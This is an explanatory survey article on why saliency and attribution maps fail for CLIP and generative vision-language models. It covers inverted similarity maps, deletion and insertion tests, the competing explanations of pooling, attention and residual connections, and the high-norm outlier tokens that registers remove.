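# Failures of saliency and attribution maps for CLIP and generative vision-language models

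## How the models work and what a saliency map claims

A saliency map, often called an attribution map, is a heatmap over an image that scores each region's importance to one output of a model. People use these maps to check what a vision model relies on. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", for example, the map should show whether the dog, the lawn or a watermark in the corner produced the label.

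CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a text. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a text as input and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers designed many of the standard saliency methods for image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and these methods often fail on both newer kinds of model. A saliency map for CLIP may highlight the background or scattered, unrelated patches. A map for a generated word may reflect the earlier words of the answer more than the image.

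### CLIP

CLIP has two separate neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single list of numbers called an embedding. Both embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared.

The more widely used versions of CLIP have a vision transformer as their image encoder, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of side P, which gives HW/P² squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel squares yields 196 of them, in a 14 by 14 grid. A linear projection turns each square into a vector, and the encoder adds a code for the square's position to make a patch token. It also adds a class token, a vector that belongs to no square. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer self-attention updates every token with a weighted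 mixture of all the tokens. After the last layer, the class token represents the whole image.

The text encoder is also a transformer. It places a start marker and an end marker around the text, and CLIP takes the text's representation from the end-of-sentence token in the top layer. A linear projection on each side then maps the class token and the end-of-sentence token into a shared space. If *u* is the resulting image embedding and *v* the text embedding, the matching score is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

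$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

To use CLIP as a classifier, one embeds a short text for each candidate label and picks the label with the highest score.

The training explains a good deal of what follows. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, found this slow, and switched to an easier task: given a batch of N images and N texts, find which text belongs to which image. The training computes all N² cosine similarities. Writing s<sub>ij</sub> for the score of image *i* with text *j*, it minimises

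$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a learned scale. One logarithm rewards picking the right text for each image, the other the right image for each text. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, every image competes against 32,767 wrong captions.

This loss compares whole images with whole texts, so a caption that mentions a dog doesn't indicate which squares contain the dog. The loss also doesn't penalise the use of context. If captions about boats usually accompany pictures of water, water is useful evidence for the word "boat", and an encoder that uses it will score better in training.

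The loss also leaves part of the network without direct supervision. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that only the class token feeds the matching score, and the patch tokens of the final layer go unused in training. Patch tokens in earlier layers do affect the score, because the class token draws on them through attention. But the training objective does not directly constrain the contents of the final layer's patch tokens, which several mapping methods use.

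### Generative vision-language models

A generative vision-language model feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-studied example. LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna through a trained matrix, which maps each patch vector into the language model's word-vector space. The language model then processes image patches in the same way as words.

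*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a typical LLaVA model, in which the encoder cuts the image into 576 patches, the projection turns them into 576 image tokens, and the model joins these to the prompt tokens in one sequence. LLaVA usually skips CLIP's final layer. For example, the LLaVA-1.5 setup in *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, takes the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. These are the last patch vectors that contribute to CLIP's class token, so training has shaped them.

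The language model then produces the answer step by step. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. For an answer of L tokens,

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image},\text{prompt})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid \text{image},\text{prompt},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

CLIP produces one score per image-text pair, whereas a generative model produces one probability per generated token, so a forty-token answer has forty outputs to explain. The token being explained is called the target token. Its probability depends on the image, the prompt and every earlier answer token, but a map over the image can show only the image's influence. *DEX-AR* (2026), which proposes a mapping method for generative models, notes that with N image tokens and T prompt tokens, the language model processes N + T + t tokens at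 step t, and every layer computes attention weights over all of them, image and text together.

A model's language prior is what it would predict from the text alone, and its strength can be measured by withholding the image. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a small projector between them. The combined model correctly answered 56.8% of the questions on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. With the images withheld, it still answered 42.3% correctly, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. On a related benchmark, the images raised accuracy on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7% but did not help on art questions. When the prior already settles a token, there is little image evidence for a map to show, but a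 heatmap scaled to its own maximum will still have a hottest region.

Current models differ from LLaVA in ways that affect maps. According to Lee and colleagues, most of them train the encoder and the language model together, whereas LLaVA keeps the encoder fixed. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists SigLIP and InternViT alongside CLIP as the most popular encoders. Some models also merge neighbouring patches before the projection. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger that follows the Qwen3.5 models and groups each s-by-s square of patches into one token. With s = 2, each image token covers four patches, so a map that scores tokens has a quarter as many cells as one that scores patches.

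Any map built from tokens also relies on each token still representing its own image patch after many layers of mixing. This is not guaranteed, because self-attention lets every token draw on every other. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the projector's output to separate object patches from background patches, and it scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The tokens therefore keep information about their part of the image, but this result doesn't show whether the language model uses that information for a given word.

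### The families of maps

A similarity map compares each of CLIP's final patch tokens with the text embedding, just as CLIP compares the class token, and colours each image patch by its similarity. CLIP does not use the final patch tokens to compute its score, so a high similarity does not necessarily mean that the region contributed to the score. Some of these maps are inverted, with higher similarity for the background than for the object.

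Class activation maps originated with convolutional classifiers, which keep their internal features in a spatial grid with many channels. The method weights each channel by its importance for the chosen output, then adds up the weighted channels. Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, gets the weights from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a channel changes.

An attention map shows how strongly one token draws on each image token in a single layer. A variant called attention rollout combines this information across layers. In CLIP, the map is the same for every text because the image encoder never receives the text. In a generative model, it can vary with the prompt and the word being generated.

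Relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, the pixel scores add up to the output score.

Masking methods don't need access to the model's internals. They hide parts of the image, run the model again, and assign importance to the parts whose absence lowers the score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) does this with thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image.

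These procedures measure different quantities, so they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many disagreements to choices that users seldom see, such as what counts as the "absence" of a feature. For example, masking a region with grey and blurring it compare the actual image with different alternatives. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, because most methods establish one only under assumptions that papers rarely state. A claim that a region is important is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output, the alternative used for comparison, and the measure of importance.

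### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a map for the label "boat" highlights the water and leaves the boat dark. Either the map misrepresents what the model used, or the model relied on the water instead of the boat, and we can't determine which from the map alone.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared an older type of image classifier, based on hand-designed features, with a neural network on the same photographs. Both did well on boats, with average precision of 71% and 77% respectively. Relevance maps showed that the neural network used the outline of the boat, while the older classifier relied mostly on water at the bottom of the picture. An image of a shipwreck on land supported this, as the neural network still found evidence for a boat in the outline while the older classifier chose "aeroplane".

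A saliency map is *plausible* if it matches the region a person would mark, and *faithful* if it matches what the model's output depends on. For that older classifier, a map that colours the water is faithful, even though it looks like a mistake. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which argues for keeping the two properties apart in research on language, suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A map that outlines the boat, for example, would lead viewers to trust a classifier that will fail when the boat is on a trailer.

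Many evaluations nonetheless score maps by their overlap with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this lowers a correct map's score whenever the model uses context, such as the road under a car. Overlap is a fair test of a method meant to locate objects, but using it to test faithfulness assumes that the model relies on the same regions people do.

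CLIP sometimes uses context. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a photograph of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, which CLIP labels correctly because of the surrounding water. The paper also attributes 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background, against 46.6% to confusion between similar categories. These figures exclude correct answers that relied on the background, such as the water ouzel, and they depend on the paper's own saliency method, so errors in that method could distort them. Still, they suggest that few of CLIP's mistakes come from relying on the background. A method whose CLIP maps highlight the background in picture after picture probably has a fault of its own.

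### Deletion and insertion

One can test a map's faithfulness without relying on what people would mark, by changing the image and observing how the model's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues built two tests on this idea that much of the later literature uses. Both tests use the map's ranking of regions from most to least important.

*Deletion* starts with the full image and removes regions in that order, replacing each with a filler such as plain grey and recording the model's score after each removal. If the map highlights the regions the score depends on, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. *Insertion* starts with an image that is all filler and restores regions in the same order. A good map makes the score rise early, so a large area is better.

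An invented photograph has four regions: boat, water, shore and sky. The model's score for "boat" is 0.10 when all four are greyed out. Revealing the water adds 0.30, and revealing the boat adds 0.10. Revealing the shore adds 0.30, but only if the water is also visible. The sky adds nothing. The full image therefore scores 0.80, and most of that comes from the setting.

Map A ranks the regions water, shore, boat, sky. Deleting the water first removes its own contribution of 0.30 and also disables the shore's contribution, so the score drops from 0.80 to 0.20. Map B, which a person would prefer, ranks them boat, shore, sky, water. Deleting the boat first lowers the score by only 0.10. The table gives the score after each deletion and the area under the straight lines joining these points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

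| Ranking and test | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Random order, mean deletion | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
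| Random order, mean insertion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Map A wins on both tests. Map B, for all its plausibility, does worse than a random ranking on both.

The last two rows average over all 24 possible orders, and their areas are equal. Suppose the regions are inserted in the order water, shore, boat, sky. Deleting them in the reverse order, starting with the sky, produces the same five images from last to first, so the two curves are mirror images and enclose the same area. The 24 orders include the reverse of every order, so the average insertion and deletion areas must be equal, however the regions interact. A single random ranking can still give an area well above or below the average. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves the corresponding result for its own versions of the two curves, with interactions of any order.

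The argument holds only if both tests use the same filler, because otherwise their intermediate images differ. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph, because a sharp-edged region on a plain canvas can itself resemble an object. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still describes this pairing as standard.

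The effect can be large. Suppose that in the invented photograph the water survives blurring well enough to count as visible, while the boat and the shore do not. Insertion now starts at 0.40, and with a random order the score rises on average through 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.80, for an area of 0.60. The average area for deletion to grey is still 0.39. The random ranking therefore has a gap of 0.21 between insertion and deletion, which counts in its favour even though it contains no information about the model.

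Stopping early also breaks the symmetry between deletion and insertion. In their tests of CLIP maps, Agarwal and colleagues replace deleted parts of the image with random noise, insert parts into a blank canvas, and stop once about half of the image has been altered. Deletion therefore tests the model only on mostly intact images, and insertion only on mostly empty ones. Methods tested under the same protocol can still be compared with one another. But checking whether a map beats chance requires running random rankings through that protocol too, and even then the result depends on how the model reacts to half-erased images, which are unlike those it was trained on.

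## CLIP maps that score the background above the object

The similarity map is the simplest saliency map for CLIP, since it needs no gradients, masks or extra training. However, it often scores the background above the object named in the text, for example a lawn above a dog when the text names the dog.

### The similarity map and its contrast

A similarity map treats each final patch token *x<sub>j</sub>* as CLIP treats the class token. If *W* is the image encoder's projection matrix and *v* the text embedding, the similarity for patch *j* is

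$$m_j=\frac{W\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\cdot v}{\|W\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\|\,\|v\|}$$

LN is the encoder's last layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in each token to a standard scale. The method arranges the similarities in the grid of patches (14 by 14 for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches), enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

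$$M_p=\frac{m_p-\min m}{\max m-\min m}$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, reported that these maps tend to be inverted, and introduced a measure that detects it, the mean score contrast (mSC). Let *F* be the pixels of the named object, as annotators outlined it, and *B* all the other pixels. The contrast for one image is the average foreground score minus the average background score:

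$$C=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{p\in F}M_p-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}M_p$$

The mSC averages *C* over the images of each category and then over the categories. It runs from −100% for a completely inverted map to 100% for a perfect one, and a map unrelated to the object scores about 0.

Suppose an image has only four patches. The two object patches have similarities of 0.16 and 0.17, and the two background patches have 0.22 and 0.24, so the two averages differ by only 0.065. Rescaling subtracts 0.16 from each similarity and divides by 0.08, which gives 0, 0.125, 0.75 and 1. The object now averages 0.0625 and the background 0.875, so the contrast is about −81%, ignoring interpolation.

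The rescaled map doesn't show how small the original differences were. Similarities of 0.200, 0.201, 0.206 and 0.208 would produce the same map and the same −81%, with a gap one tenth as large. Conversely, adding a third, extreme background patch with a similarity of 0.56 to the first image would shrink the contrast to about −44%, even though the gap between the raw averages would grow from 0.065 to 0.175. Rescaling can't change the sign of a single image's contrast, but the size of the contrast is a poor guide to the size of the underlying differences.

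The more common measure of overlap, mean intersection over union (mIoU), cannot detect inversion, because a low score could come from an inverted map or from an uninformative one. It compares the object with the region of the map above a threshold, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image. For a badly inverted map, that threshold is often so low that the whole image counts as the object, and the score then equals the fraction of the image that the object fills.

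### Measurements on unmodified CLIP

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the contrast for five versions of CLIP on four datasets with outlined objects. The image encoder is a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) in two versions and a vision transformer in the other three. The table gives the mSC in per cent.

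| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |

All twenty values are negative. A larger model doesn't help. ViT-L/14, the largest of the three transformers, has the most negative contrast on every dataset except ImageNet-S50. The wording of the text doesn't seem to matter much either. The 2023 measurements average the text embedding over 85 phrasings, such as "a photo of a dog", while the 2022 paper used a single phrasing and also found negative contrasts in all fifteen of its comparisons.

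These are averages, and some individual maps do score the object above the background. But other groups have found the same tendency with different measures. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, checked whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside a box around the named object. On COCO it did for 19.9% of objects with ViT-B/16 and 14.0% with ViT-L/14. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, ranked all 576 patches of each image by their similarity to a longer phrase that singles out one object. The patches on that object clustered near the bottom of the ranking. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) compares patches with individual text tokens and notes that a token describing an object has low similarity with the patches that contain the object.

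### What reversing the map gains

To correct inverted maps, Li and colleagues tried replacing *M* with 1 − *M* in 2022, a method they called Reversed CLIP, or RCLIP. The subtraction flips the sign of every image's contrast, so the gain in contrast is automatic whatever caused the inversion. Overlap, which reversal does not automatically increase, also improved substantially. For ViT-B/16, mIoU rose from 17.46% to 36.32% on VOC 2012, from 9.80% to 24.80% on COCO and from 27.94% to 47.38% on ImageNet-S50. Reversal also beat Grad-CAM, whose maps for this model were inverted on average.

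So the raw map does contain information about where the object is, but with the wrong sign. Reversing the map helps find objects but is a poor basis for an explanation, because no step in CLIP's computation corresponds to subtracting a patch's similarity from 1, and because reversal spoils any map that was already right.

Lee and Choi used reversed CLIP similarity to choose which image tokens to keep in GLaMM, a generative vision-language model that outlines the object a phrase describes. They discarded most of the tokens to save computation. Averaged over four settings that kept between 29 and 288 of the 576 tokens, GLaMM scored 66.1 with the tokens least similar to the phrase, 65.0 with randomly selected tokens, and 52.7 with the most similar ones. High similarity therefore reliably marked tokens that GLaMM could do without, but low similarity was only slightly better than chance at picking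 out useful ones. This may be partly because GLaMM also needs some background to draw a boundary. Oh and Kim (2026), in *AnchorPrune*, also rank tokens by reversed similarity, but they treat it only as a rough guide to priority, not as a calibrated measure of relevance.

### Why nothing corrects the final patch tokens

The last layer's attention step shows why the final patch tokens of a transformer-based CLIP play no part in the matching score. Leaving out the division of attention into parallel heads, it updates the class token *x*<sub>0</sub> as follows:

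$$x_0'=x_0+\sum_{j}\alpha_{0j}\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$$

Here α<sub>0j</sub> is the class token's weight on token *j*, and the matrix *W<sub>OV</sub>* determines what the class token receives from that token. The sum uses the patch tokens as they *enter* the layer. The layer also updates each patch token, but no later step uses the updated versions. The score therefore has no gradient with respect to the final patch tokens, so Zhao and colleagues had to take features from the layer before when they applied Grad-CAM to CLIP. The ResNet versions end in an attention-pooling layer that works similarly, and only its pooled output enters the score.

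This explains how the final patch tokens can be wrong without harming CLIP's accuracy, but not why they are wrong in a consistent direction. If the tokens were just noisy, the contrasts would scatter around zero. Their errors can be systematic because the same weights compute the patch tokens and the class token, and training tuned those weights for the class token.

The patch information that does reach the score points to the object rather than the background. Each term of the sum above belongs to one patch. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) projects each patch's terms into the space that CLIP shares with text, adds them up over layers and heads, and compares the result with the text embedding. On 4,276 ImageNet images, a thresholded version of this map assigned 75.21% of pixels correctly to object or background,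 against 65.67% for a plain attention map. The method subtracts the average map over all ImageNet categories, which removes any pattern common to all texts. It also counts only direct contributions, although earlier layers may already have moved information from one patch to another.

### Pooling

Li and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the way CLIP pools an image's features into one embedding. To try to rule out a poor image encoder as the cause, they first initialized the encoder with weights from DINO, a vision transformer trained on images alone whose attention follows the outlines of objects well. The attention maps improved, but the similarity map still highlighted the background.

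Next, they froze CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and trained only new image and text projection matrices on about three million captioned images. The contrast was −13.86% with CLIP's own attention-based pooling and −4.11% with average pooling, which takes the mean of each channel over all patches. It rose to 16.67% with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each channel.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to a "semantic shift". For each of the 512 channels in the embedding, they located the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. These patches cluster on the object under max pooling, but under attention pooling many of them move from object to background or the reverse. On VOC 2012, an average of 193.5 of the 512 channels moved in this way, and 248.3 did so when the object filled between a quarter and three quarters of the image.

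These counts are weak evidence that features move systematically to the wrong region, because chance alone would produce similar counts. If an object fills a share *p* of the image and the two patches for a channel are independent random picks, they fall on opposite sides of the object's boundary with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For objects that fill between a quarter and three quarters of the image, this probability is between 37.5% and 50%. The observed 248.3 channels are 48.5% of the total, which is compatible with pooled values that have no particular location.

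The max-pooling result is stronger. The encoder was the same in all three conditions, so the final patch tokens must contain usable information about the object that CLIP's original projection doesn't bring out. But the experiment changes both which tokens enter the training loss and how they are pooled. Average and max pooling both include the final patch tokens in the loss, while CLIP's own pooling leaves them out. Average pooling removed most of the inversion, which suggests that including these tokens matters in itself. Only max pooling made the contrast positive, perhaps because it takes each channel's value from a single patch and so rewards a match between the text and a specific location.

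*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) compares the same three kinds of pooling in a larger experiment that also trains the encoders. The models all start from identical pre-trained weights. The table gives the mIoU on VOC when each patch is given the label whose text is most similar to it, alongside ImageNet classification accuracy.

| Pooling | VOC mIoU, 12M training pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 12M pairs | VOC mIoU, 134M pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 134M pairs |
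|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 4.0 | 46.0 | 4.1 | 60.2 |
| Average | 11.6 | 44.0 | 17.9 | 60.0 |
| Max | 50.8 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 59.0 |

The choice of pooling greatly affects what the patch tokens can locate, and with more training data, changing it lowers classification accuracy by about one point. This result doesn't directly concern inversion, because a model can label patches badly either when its maps are inverted or when they barely vary across the image. The second case fits the paper's description of CLIP, which labels every location in a photograph of a bird "bird", including the background. This would be expected if the patch tokens had absorbed information about the whole image.

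In the same paper, the image encoder's starting weights made a large difference under max pooling. With 12 million training pairs, the mIoU was 50.8 when the encoder started from DINO, 32.9 from random weights and 22.5 from a network trained to classify ImageNet. Li and colleagues' DINO swap shows that an encoder with good localisation isn't enough to cure the inversion, but it doesn't show that the encoder is irrelevant.

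### Self-attention and the residual connection

In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues attributed the problem instead to the self-attention layers, where each token produces a query, a key and a value vector. A patch takes in a weighted mixture of the tokens' values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match its query. Because different matrices produce the queries and the keys, two patches can match without having similar content, so a patch on the dog can draw mostly on patches of the lawn.

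To test this, they replaced the query-key comparison with one between values, so that each patch draws mainly on itself and on patches with similar content. Making this change in the last layer of ViT-B/16, without any training, raised the contrast on PASCAL Context from −16.73% to 29.13%. This result is more direct evidence about the cause than the pooling experiments, because the change leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. The change became part of a fuller repair called CLIP Surgery.

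They also measured how much of the attention from the highest-scoring patch on the similarity map falls on the object. In the original model, the share was usually low. This measure may be partly circular, because the highest-scoring patch on an inverted map tends to lie in the background, and a background patch that attends to other background patches is attending to patches similar to itself.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ClearCLIP* that the main cause is the last layer's residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to the output of its attention step. Using ViT-B/16 to label the patches of COCO-Stuff images, they got an mIoU of 11.6 from the attention output alone, 0.01 from the residual alone and 4.4 from their sum. In CLIP's residual, but not in DINO's, a few channels have very large values in nearly every patch, so the patch vectors point in similar directions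 and cosine similarity barely distinguishes them. Min-max rescaling then magnifies the small differences that remain between patches.

On this view, value-value attention works at least partly because its output is larger and so outweighs the residual. To support this, Lan and colleagues multiplied the ordinary attention output by a constant before adding the residual. Larger constants improved segmentation even though the attention pattern stayed the same. In ViT-L/14, where the residual is much larger, some of the modified attention patterns did worse than the original.

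Liu and colleagues come closest to locating the inversion. They split the last layer into its components and read out each one as if it were the final patch token. Over the COCO validation images, they measured each component's average response to the correct category inside the object's box and subtracted its average response outside the box.

| Component used for the map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
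|---|---|---|
| Layer input (the residual) | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| Attention output | 0.091 | 0.111 |
| Attention output plus residual | −0.043 | −0.048 |
| Output of the feed-forward network | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Final patch token | −0.042 | −0.048 |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 0.275 | 0.287 |

The output of CLIP's ordinary attention is not inverted. The gap turns negative when the layer adds the residual, and the feed-forward network that follows hardly changes it. At least in vision transformers, this is evidence against the claim that query-key attention in the last layer produces the inversion by itself.

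Gaps in cosine similarity don't add up, because cosine similarity depends on the length of the whole vector. This is why combining a positive gap of 0.091 with a slightly negative one can give −0.043. In an invented example, the attention output has a component of 1.0 along the text direction in an object patch and 0.9 in a background patch, and both patches also have a component of 2 in some other direction. Their similarities to the text are 0.45 and 0.41. Adding a residual at right angles to both directions, with length 5 in the object patch and 3 in the background patch, changes the similarities to 0.18 and 0.24. This inverts the map, even though the residual itself has no similarity to the text in either patch. Whether object patches in CLIP have longer residuals than background patches is a conjecture, but it is easy to check.

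The residual connection can't be the whole explanation either. The attention-pooling layer at the end of CLIP's ResNet versions has no residual connection, yet the ResNet-50 map on VOC 2012 has the most negative contrast of the twenty. Either the fault has different causes in the two families of encoder, or both accounts describe symptoms of something earlier in the network. The slightly negative gap at the input to the last layer fits the second possibility.

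### Weak gradients and the start token

Lee and Choi attribute the inversion to training. The gradient of CLIP's loss reaches a patch only through the class token, roughly in proportion to the attention weight α<sub>0j</sub>. They argue that object patches align only weakly with the class token, so they receive weaker gradients and keep local detail instead of moving towards the meaning of the text.

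Their evidence is correlational. Patches with high class-token attention also align with the text, and object patches rank low in similarity to both the class token and the end-of-sentence token. The argument is incomplete because the same weights process every patch, so a strong gradient through a background patch also changes how the encoder treats objects. The gradient is also that of the patch tokens entering the last layer, since the final patch tokens receive none. Liu and colleagues' results suggest instead that the class token's attention selects evidence from the object. In the last layer, the patches' values show almost no gap between object and background (0.000 for ViT-B/16), while their contributions, which include the class token's attention weights, show the largest gap of any component.

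The other half of Lee and Choi's account is about the text encoder. In its last layer, the end-of-sentence token gives 0.68 of its attention to the start token, 0.14 to the words that describe the object, and 0.15 to the words of the surrounding instruction, such as "please segment". They conclude that the text embedding lacks detail about the object, which makes the inversion worse.

In CLIP's text encoder, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token's representation is the same for every text. Heavy attention to it adds the same vector to every text embedding. This could give the maps for different texts a common pattern, but it doesn't explain why that pattern should favour the background. The embedding can still contain the content of the words when their attention weights in the last layer are low, because earlier layers can already have passed that content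 on. CLIP could hardly classify images by their labels if the embedding lacked this content.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Several of these causes can operate together. Because CLIP pools through the class token, the final patch tokens do not enter the loss, so training does not correct an unsuitable attention pattern or an oversized residual in the last layer. The text encoder's focus on the start token could also add a pattern common to all texts. The accounts conflict on whether the last layer's attention or its residual inverts the map, and on whether the class token neglects or favours object patches.

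To separate the effect of attention from that of the residual, one could switch the last layer to value-value attention and then shrink each patch's attention output to its original length. If the contrast stayed positive, the improvement would come from the choice of which patches to mix. If it turned negative again, the earlier improvement came from outweighing the residual. One could also replace every patch's residual with the average residual across all patches. If the contrast were then positive, the fault would lie in the differences between the patches' residuals. If it were negative, the fault would lie in what the residuals have in common.

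The models in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* could already be used to test the effect of pooling, by measuring contrast instead of segmentation. If contrast were near zero under average pooling but clearly negative under the class token, that would mean leaving patch tokens out of the loss is enough to cause the inversion.

Texts that name parts of the background would test whether CLIP's maps are reversed or the background scores high for every text. A map for "sky" should be darkest on the sky in the first case and look correct in the second. PASCAL Context has labels for regions such as sky and grass as well as for objects, but the published averages combine them. If the background does score high for every text, subtracting the average text embedding from each text's embedding before computing the map would then show how much of that pattern comes from the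 text side, including the start token.

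## Scattered hot spots and repairs that change CLIP's computation

CLIP's similarity maps also contain small bright spots in places unrelated to the text, such as a patch of empty sky in a map for "dog". Li and colleagues (2023) reported these spots in both the ResNet and transformer versions of CLIP, and in Grad-CAM maps. Reversing a map does not remove them, because a patch that stands out from its neighbours still stands out afterwards.

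Scattered hot spots in CLIP's maps have two main explanations. One is that all text embeddings share a component, which puts the same spots in every label's map. The other is that a few patch tokens stop representing their own part of the image and store information about the whole image. Three repairs, ECLIP, CLIP Surgery and ClearCLIP, produce much cleaner maps by changing part of CLIP's computation. Researchers disagree about whether these maps still explain CLIP.

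### Spots that appear for every text

Li and colleagues drew a similarity map for an empty string, which contains only the start and end markers. The map had bright spots much like those in the maps for real labels. They attribute this to "redundant features". Because CLIP learns to recognise a very large number of categories, only a few features respond to any one of them, and the rest add a pattern unrelated to the label.

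A little algebra shows how this could work. Write each text embedding as $v_t=\bar v+d_t$, where $\bar v$ is the part that all texts share and $d_t$ is the part specific to text *t*. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, patch *j* then has the similarity

$$x_j\cdot v_t=x_j\cdot\bar v+x_j\cdot d_t$$

The first term is the same for every text. If it varies more across patches than the second term, the maps for all labels look alike, with spots wherever the first term is large.

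The shared part may come from the start token, which Lee and Choi found receives most of the end-of-sentence token's attention. An empty string contains little besides the start token, so its embedding may share a large component with the embeddings of real texts. Lee and Choi did not test whether this causes the spots.

The numerical evidence for redundant features is weaker than the visual evidence. On PASCAL Context, Li and colleagues found that the maps for correct labels were closer to the empty-string map than to a blank map of zeros. But that would often be true of unrelated maps too. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 per pixel on average, while each differs from a blank map by 0.50. Comparing the label's map with an empty-string map from a different image would be a stricter test.

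### Patches that store information about the whole image

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced bright spots in the attention maps of vision transformers to a few patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). They worked mainly with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. In its largest version, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

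Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. The models identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but far better for classifying the whole image. Models identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from one outlier token, against 17.1% from an ordinary token and 87.3% from the class token. They concluded that the network discards the local content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

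The remedy was to train models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers then disappeared from the image, including in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. But OpenCLIP's segmentation score on ADE20K barely changed, from 26.6 to 26.7, and its score for finding objects without labels on VOC 2007 fell from 38.8 to 37.1. DINOv2's score on the same object-finding test rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

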